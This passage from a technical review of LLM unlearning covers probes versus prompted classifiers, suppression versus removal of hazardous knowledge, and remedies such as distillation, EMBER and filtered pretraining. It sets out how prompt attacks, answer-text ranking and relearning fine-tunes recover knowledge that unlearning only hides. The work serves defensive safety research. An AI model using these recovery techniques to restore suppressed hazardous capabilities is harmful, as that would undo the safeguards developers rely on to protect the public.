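Detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks is closer to unlearning a dual-use subject, because such requests resemble ordinary security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted Gemini models. The best probes had error rates similar to those of prompted Flash and the larger Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Eight other prompts did not significantly improve the prompted models' results, so a poor choice of prompt probably doesn't explain why they did no better than the probes. But probes trained on short requests generalised badly to long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design, and deliberate attacks remained a problem.

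Other studies of probes alone fit this pattern. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), average accuracy across many types of harm fell from 0.90 on test data to 0.65 on data from other sources. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 83 to 99 percent on three benchmarks. It concludes that the activations already contain safety information that simple classifiers can use, though it tested only one model.

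In these comparisons, prompted judgement improves with model size more reliably than probes do. McKenzie and colleagues' probes outperformed prompted models with 1 billion parameters but did worse than those with 27 and 70 billion. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on the same data caught 41.7 percent of one unfamiliar set of harmful requests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 16.7 percent with the 70-billion one. Qwen's results rose and then fell as model size increased.

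These studies all classify whole requests or conversations, but unlearning needs a factor for each possible next token. Training then pushes the model towards whatever the signal misses. Good detection is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that a signal would produce good unlearning.

### An experiment that would settle it

A controlled comparison would keep the base model, forget and retain texts, adapters and losses fixed, and change only the reweighting factor. The factor would come from ELM's prompt pair, a classifier on the model's activations, or a pair of small trained models like those in DExperts. A run with the novice prompt alone would show what the ratio adds, and a run with factors shuffled between tokens would show how much of the effect comes from training towards any altered target. The guidance strengths should give all the targets the same average KL divergence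 from the base model on forget-set passages, and each method should get the same number of tuning runs.

Before training, the researchers would measure each signal's errors on familiar texts, paraphrases, texts from new sources and harmless texts about neighbouring subjects. After training, they would test the models on WMDP, the neighbouring subjects and open-ended questions. Repeating this with several random seeds and at least three model sizes in one family would show whether better classification leads to better unlearning. It would also test Gandikota and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have more precise internal classifiers.

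### Choosing a signal

| | Prompts to the same model | Separately trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | A few words, as the model interprets them | Labelled examples |
| Extra computation per token, if used during generation | Two runs of the model | Under 0.1 percent of a run for a small layer, about half a run for a partial copy |
| Unfamiliar text | Strong in detection by large models | Often weak without varied training data |
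| Larger base model | Detection generally improves | No consistent improvement for probes |
| Error rates | Measurable, but not reported for ELM | Usually measured during development |
| New base model | Same prompt, possibly different judgement | Unchanged if it has its own weights, otherwise needs retraining |

Prompts are better supported than a classifier when the model is large, the concept is new and few reliable labels exist. Only prompts were tested here on broad hazardous subjects, since Block and colleagues tested their classifier on invented authors. The case for prompts is weak for a small model, because small models are worse at detecting a concept when prompted and may struggle to imitate a novice.

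A trained classifier is the better supported choice when the developer runs the model on its own servers, can label examples of real use and has to keep computation low. It also suits a developer who must document error rates or change the boundary often. The labelled examples should include harmless texts that share the vocabulary and format of the hazardous ones, or the classifier may learn the format instead of the hazard.

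A developer can also combine the model's own judgement with a separate classifier. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and language models made different kinds of errors. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate, though with wide error bars, by consulting a prompted model in the 8 percent of cases where the probe was uncertain. If a developer used ELM's prompts in 8 percent of conversations, and those were of average length, generation would take an average of 1.16 runs per token instead of 3. A developer could also multiply the two factors. In the three-token example, the technical term falls to 0.06 if only the classifier fails and 0.05 if only the novice prompt fails, but is still 0.36 if both fail.

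## Whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Prompt pairs, classifiers and rewards all score only the text a model generates. Training on any of them ends when that text is right, even if the weights still hold the facts about the concept. Suppression may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It protects much less when the weights are published, because anyone can then train the model further and may bring the facts back.

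### How a fact can remain

Suppose a user asks a model who teaches potions at Hogwarts. The probability of a right answer is the probability that the model talks about the books, multiplied by the probability that it then gives the right name. Unlearning can lower either factor. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Talks about the books | Right name, if it does | States the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
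| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge suppressed | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge removed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

A model that suppresses a fact generates it less often than a model that lacks it, because the second model's guesses are sometimes right. A low probability therefore cannot show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, and unlearning may even look more successful when the knowledge is intact.

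Gradient-based training can end in suppression even though the loss treats the two outcomes alike. Take a network so small that its output is $gk$, where $k$ stands for a stored fact and $g$ for a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output. It starts with $k=3$ and $g=1$, and training minimises $L=\frac12(gk)^2$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g}=gk^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k}=g^2k$$

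At the start the first gradient is 9 and the second is 3, so training closes the gate three times as fast as it shrinks the fact. If the steps are small, $k^2-g^2$ keeps its initial value of 8, so $k$ is $\sqrt8$, about 2.83, when $g$ reaches zero. The output is then zero, but $k$ still has 94 percent of its starting value. Both gradients are also zero, so more training of the same kind changes nothing. Any later training that opened the gate would restore the output without relearning the fact. If the gate had started at 3 and the fact at 1, the same training would have erased the fact, so the example proves only that suppression is possible.

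Some researchers think unlearning usually suppresses knowledge rather than removes it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) cites earlier evidence that methods relying only on backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, deactivate unwanted capabilities without removing them. Its example is direct preference optimisation, from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO. ELM also relies on backpropagation, and its Zephyr adapter leaves every original weight in place, so at best the adapter stops the later layers from using the knowledge they store.

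### ELM's own checks

Gandikota and colleagues looked for traces of the knowledge by training probes on each layer's activations to pick out the right answers to WMDP questions. After ELM, the probes' accuracy was near chance at every layer. This is better evidence of removal than a low test score, because if the model still worked out the answer and only blocked it at the end, a probe in the middle layers should have found it. In contrast, an early independent evaluation found that the Who's Harry Potter model represented latent knowledge of the books about as well as the original model did.

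The second check compared the size of the activations on text about the concept. Both ELM and RMU disturb the activations in the early layers. They return to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stay disturbed with RMU. This may explain why ELM's text has a lower perplexity than RMU's on Zephyr, since ELM's later layers receive input much like what they received in training. *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, similarly concludes that RMU mostly works by adding a lot of "junk" to the residual stream (the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to) whenever the text is hazardous, which makes the output incoherent.

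Neither measuring activation size nor probing can prove that the knowledge is gone. Activations of normal size can still carry a fact. A probe can miss information stored in a form too complex for it to decode, and it covers only the activations that its test questions produce. An adapter can change the answer to a question only if it detects that question, and the original weights process any question it misses much as they did before.

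*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight methods with altered prompts. ELM's accuracy rose to 57.3 percent, while RMU's held steady. A model that either knew an answer or guessed would need to know about 43 percent of the answers to score as high as ELM did, so the probes that scored near chance had evidently missed much of what the model still knew. RMU's better result is weak evidence of removal, because if RMU fills the activations with noise whenever the subject comes up, changing the prompt may have little effect even when the facts are still in the weights.

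### Fourteen of 23 models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a November 2026 study from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked for suppressed answers in many unlearned models. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. According to the news site Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the researchers gave WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions to 23 public models that had undergone unlearning for the subject. The models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up, so by the usual score they seemed to have forgotten the subject.

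The usual score depends on which letter, A to D, the model ranks highest. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities of each answer's full text. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Suppose the original model gives the four answer texts length-adjusted probabilities of 0.30, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, with the correct one first. After unlearning, these fall to 0.03, 0.02, 0.015 and 0.01, and the model gives each letter a probability of 0.25. The correct text is now a tenth as likely as before, but the model still ranks it above the others, while a test based on letters shows no knowledge. To choose a letter, the model has to connect the answer to its label, and disrupting that step is enough to ruin the score.

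The figure of 14 needs some care, because a model can rank an answer first for its wording without knowing anything about the subject. Zephyr scored 44.3 percent on these questions before unlearning. If it either knew an answer or guessed at random, about two in five of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and any preference for certain wording that led to a lucky guess may survive unlearning. Testing a model that had never read about cybersecurity would show how often the correct text ranks first because of its wording alone. The other nine models are not clear successes either. They ranked the correct text first on no more than half of the questions, but that could still be well above the 25 percent expected from chance.

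As Infobae points out, the study also did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack, and it covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones.

### Disrupted computation and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap traced the lost answers to individual neurons. A neuron is one unit of a layer's multi-layer perceptron. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so a neuron that becomes fifty times as active adds a vector fifty times as long.

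They found two patterns. In the first, unlearning disrupts the computation of the answer. Infobae reports that some neurons become 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text while staying weak on other text. If a neuron normally adds a vector of length 0.1, the increase lengthens that vector to between 2 and 10, enough to outweigh a fact that contributes a vector of length 1. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that training ties to a trigger, which here is the subject itself. In some of the models, a small group of changed neurons accounted for many of the lost answers, while neurons chosen at random accounted for almost none.

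The methods that score best on the standard test follow this pattern. This is expected because a disturbance that appears only on cybersecurity text ruins the answers to hazardous questions without affecting MMLU scores. RMU's developers designed their loss to produce a similar disturbance.

In the second pattern, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which during training simulates attempts to relearn the subject, all work this way. The damage extends to text on other subjects. Ifeng's *Anthropic Exposes AI's Fake Forgetting* (2026, in Chinese) reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text become 3 to 50 times as active, or several hundred times with TAR.

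Suppression in the late layers is consistent with the losses used by gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, which depend only on output probabilities. A change close to the output can lower a probability directly, whatever the earlier layers have computed. The link with general damage also makes sense, since changing neurons that are active on every text would affect other subjects too.

It is unclear whether ELM removes knowledge or only suppresses it. The figure of 14 in 23 should not be read as a result about ELM, because neither Infobae nor Ifeng mentions it. Between them, they name gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, TAR, K-FADE and CUT. ELM's losses also depend only on output probabilities, but its adapters act in layers 4 to 7, which is too early to block an answer directly at the end of the network. If ELM suppresses knowledge, it more likely does so through an early disruption, which would also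 fit its near-chance probe results.

### Why facts are hard to cut out

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall single facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Ifeng reports that 15 of 18 test facts required changing between 44 and 273 of the model's about 460,000 neurons.

That is less than a tenth of a percent of the neurons, but removing one fact is still difficult because the same neurons are also used for other facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" to the output for questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could affect its knowledge of the Bible.

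A model that really lacks a fact may give a plausible wrong answer. When Shone and Dunlap altered the neurons used to recall Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer who fits the remaining clues, rather than falling silent or producing gibberish. ELM is meant to produce similar behavior, where the model lacks the knowledge but still writes fluently.

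Shone and Dunlap conclude from this overlap that a technique that really deleted hazardous knowledge might do badly on today's tests, since it would probably damage related knowledge as well. It is therefore easier to bring WMDP scores close to chance while barely changing MMLU scores by suppressing knowledge than by removing it. They also suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that lies outside the forget set. The Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. notes that the study does not prove that complete removal is impossible, because its results apply to particular models and methods.

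### Tests on invented authors and unrelated facts

A week after Shone and Dunlap's post, Microsoft published a more controlled study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested six unlearning methods on facts about invented authors. As with TOFU, a model could only have learned these facts from the researchers' training data, so if it still gives specific correct answers after unlearning, it has almost certainly kept some of that knowledge.

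Standard tests suggested that the models had forgotten. But when the researchers changed the questions and used other prompts, they recovered facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That is the highest figure, not an average, so we can learn little from it about the best of the six methods. Still, facts about invented authors should be easier to unlearn than virology.

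The idea that unlearning mostly hides knowledge is older than either study. In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a test to distinguish removing knowledge from making it harder to access. They divided the facts that unlearning should have removed into two groups, gave an attacker the first group, and measured how much of the second the attacker could recover from the model. The test requires the two groups to be unrelated. One of their datasets lists historical events and their years, and learning one event's year does not reveal another's. For another dataset, they used MMLU and put each subject entirely in one group. They also filtered WMDP to remove questions about the same fact and questions that test a skill. If the model can answer questions from the second group after the attack, it must be relying largely on knowledge it already had.

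The attack recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, which summarises the work, states that none of the techniques tested could remove a significant fraction of the information.

The 88 percent slightly overstates the recovery, because part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing. Suppose a model scored 60 percent before unlearning and 52.8 percent after the attack, which is 88 percent of 60. Guessing among four options scores 25 percent on average, so the model's advantage over guessing was 35 points before unlearning and 27.8 after the attack, or 79 percent of the original advantage.

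*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that such tests do not settle the matter. When a test includes further training, that training may teach the model new facts instead of uncovering old ones. Deeb and Roger's separate groups address this problem only if the groups have nothing useful in common, and questions on different subjects can still share a pattern, for example if the correct option tends to be the longest. The best control is a model that has never learned the material, because it shows how much the further training alone can teach. Such a model is easy to make when the material concerns invented authors, but very expensive to make when it concerns virology.

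### When the target is perfect

ELM's target distribution estimates how an ignorant writer would continue a text, and that estimate could be poor. But an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests that a better target would not solve the problem of hidden knowledge.

The researchers trained one model on both the retain data and the forget data, and a second model, the oracle, on the retain data alone. Concept unlearning normally lacks such a retrained reference model. The researchers then fine-tuned the first model on the oracle's logits until the two behaved almost identically, which is nearly perfect unlearning by any test of outputs alone.

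The two models still differed internally. When the researchers trained both on the forgotten capability, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the oracle, also learned the capability much more slowly than the fine-tuned model. Both of these models had been trained to imitate the oracle but started from different weights, so the fine-tuned model's fast relearning must come from what its starting weights already contained.

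This is directly relevant to ELM, which also fine-tunes a trained model to match target probabilities. Better prompts, a better classifier or a better choice of η could bring those targets closer to what a model without the knowledge would produce, but the knowledge could still remain in the fine-tuned model's weights. Xu and colleagues' criterion for exact unlearning, which compares distributions of models and not only their answers, therefore seems more justified.

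### Training a fresh model on the outputs

The same experiment points to a remedy. If the old weights are the problem, a developer can leave them behind:

1. Apply an unlearning method to the original model, so that its outputs no longer show the concept.
2. Create a new model with random weights.
3. Train the new model to reproduce the unlearned model's probabilities on a large collection of text.

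The new model, called the student, learns only what its teacher's outputs contain. If the teacher has suppressed a fact completely, the student never learns it, so the fact is absent from the student rather than suppressed. An ELM-trained model could serve as the teacher, and its fluent text would be an advantage because the student would learn to imitate it.

The student can also learn what the teacher still leaks. In the earlier example of four answer texts, unlearning made the correct text ten times less likely but still the most likely of the four. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly would rank the texts in the same order. In practice the student might rank them differently, because cross-entropy gives little weight to very unlikely tokens, so training would correct errors on them slowly. But using a teacher like the 14 models in Shone and Dunlap's study is still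 risky, and a developer should compare the student with the teacher on the answer texts as well as the answer letters.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a fresh model has to learn grammar, arithmetic and everything else again. On the rough assumption that a training update takes as much computation as three ordinary runs, running the teacher adds a third to the computation for each training token. Applying ELM's formula directly, without training an adapter first, would take three teacher runs per token and double the computation. A company that already makes small models by imitating large ones would need much less extra computation, since it could unlearn the concept in the large model before a step it already planned to take.

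A variant called UNDO only partly resets the weights. It can be set anywhere between conventional unlearning, which takes little compute but is easy to reverse, and a full reset. Readers of the *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* post disagreed about its value. One found the adjustable trade-off scientifically interesting but doubted that anyone wanted the intermediate settings, and had expected much stronger results.

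The discussion also produced an alternative that needs no unlearned teacher. A developer would train a classifier on a small amount of labelled data and use it during distillation to pick out the tokens that belong to the concept. The student would skip those tokens or receive noise as their target, and would learn the original model's probabilities for the rest. This again raises the choice between a separate classifier and the model's own judgement. If the classifier misses a dangerous passage, the student learns the original model's full probabilities for it, whereas an unlearned teacher that recognises the passage only weakly may still lower some of them.

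### Removing the concept from the embeddings

Another approach, EMBER (June 2026), keeps the old weights and changes the token embeddings, which most unlearning methods leave alone. A token's embedding is the vector that the model looks up for it before the first layer. The embedding of "Hogwarts" can be thought of as a sum of features, some for being a name, some for being a school and some for belonging to Harry Potter. EMBER erases the target concept's features from the embeddings.

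ELM's adapters begin at layer 4, and RMU trains a few neighbouring layers. Both methods leave the embeddings of hazardous words unchanged, so the first layers still receive the information that identifies the concept, and later training can build on it. If the embeddings no longer contain that information, the model has to rebuild it from the surrounding words.

EMBER is used in addition to other erasure methods. The researchers tested leading methods with and without it, including RMU and the more recent CRISP, along with a variant that erases the concept from the model's perceptrons. They measured how well each combination removed the concept, how much else it damaged, how coherent the text was, and how much of the concept the model could relearn. Adding EMBER consistently improved the existing methods and made the text only marginally less coherent.

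The largest gains were in resistance to relearning. On a Llama model, accuracy after relearning was 35 percent with EMBER, compared with 70 to 76 percent for earlier methods. For RMU and CRISP, EMBER lowered accuracy after relearning by at least 31 percent. We can't infer from these figures what EMBER would add to ELM, but the combination is worth testing because ELM leaves the embeddings untouched.

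The result fits the idea that knowledge survives in the parts of a model that unlearning doesn't reach, but it doesn't prove that EMBER removes the knowledge. On questions with four options, 35 percent is still above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The later layers also keep what they store, and after EMBER they may only lack the input that would bring it out. Embeddings also suit some concepts better than others. "Hogwarts" belongs to one fictional world, while "culture", "strain" and "host" are ordinary words that virologists use in a special sense. Erasing virology from the embedding of "host" would leave the rest of its meaning intact only if the features separate cleanly.

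### Keeping the knowledge separate from the start

The alternatives to unlearning start during pretraining, when the model first learns from large amounts of text. Shone and Dunlap themselves suggest separating dangerous information at that stage.

A technique called GRAM confines chosen categories of knowledge, such as advanced virology, to separate modules of the network, which a developer can remove before publishing the model. AE Studio (2026), which developed the technique with Anthropic, reports that a single model trained this way matched several models trained separately from scratch, at every scale it evaluated. The company also reports that the published part resisted simulated attempts to train the knowledge back in. Its press release includes no figures for that resistance, so outside tests would be useful.

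Modules also suit the arrangement Li and colleagues had in mind, in which the public gets one version of a model and approved users get another. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes modules that a developer can switch on or off to control what the model knows. The developer would then need to train only one model, and could offer the virologist's version without keeping a complete second set of weights.

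The other way is to filter the training data so that the model never trains on the hazardous texts. In one study, researchers built a multi-stage filter to remove texts about dual-use biology and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The resulting models were substantially resistant to tampering, whereas safeguards added after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

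Filtering has a classifier problem similar to Temper-Then-Tilt's. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token article are hazardous, deleting the article also removes 950 harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Its classifiers use a small fraction of the computation needed for pretraining, and imperfect ones can still work well. The developer lowers the threshold to catch more hazardous tokens, then trains for longer to make up for the additional harmless tokens lost.

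Filtering cannot prevent a model from inferring information, as Bogen and colleagues' phone number example shows. Both approaches also require the developer to name the hazardous subjects before pretraining. If the model already exists or nobody foresaw the danger, the developer still has to choose between unlearning methods and a fresh student model.
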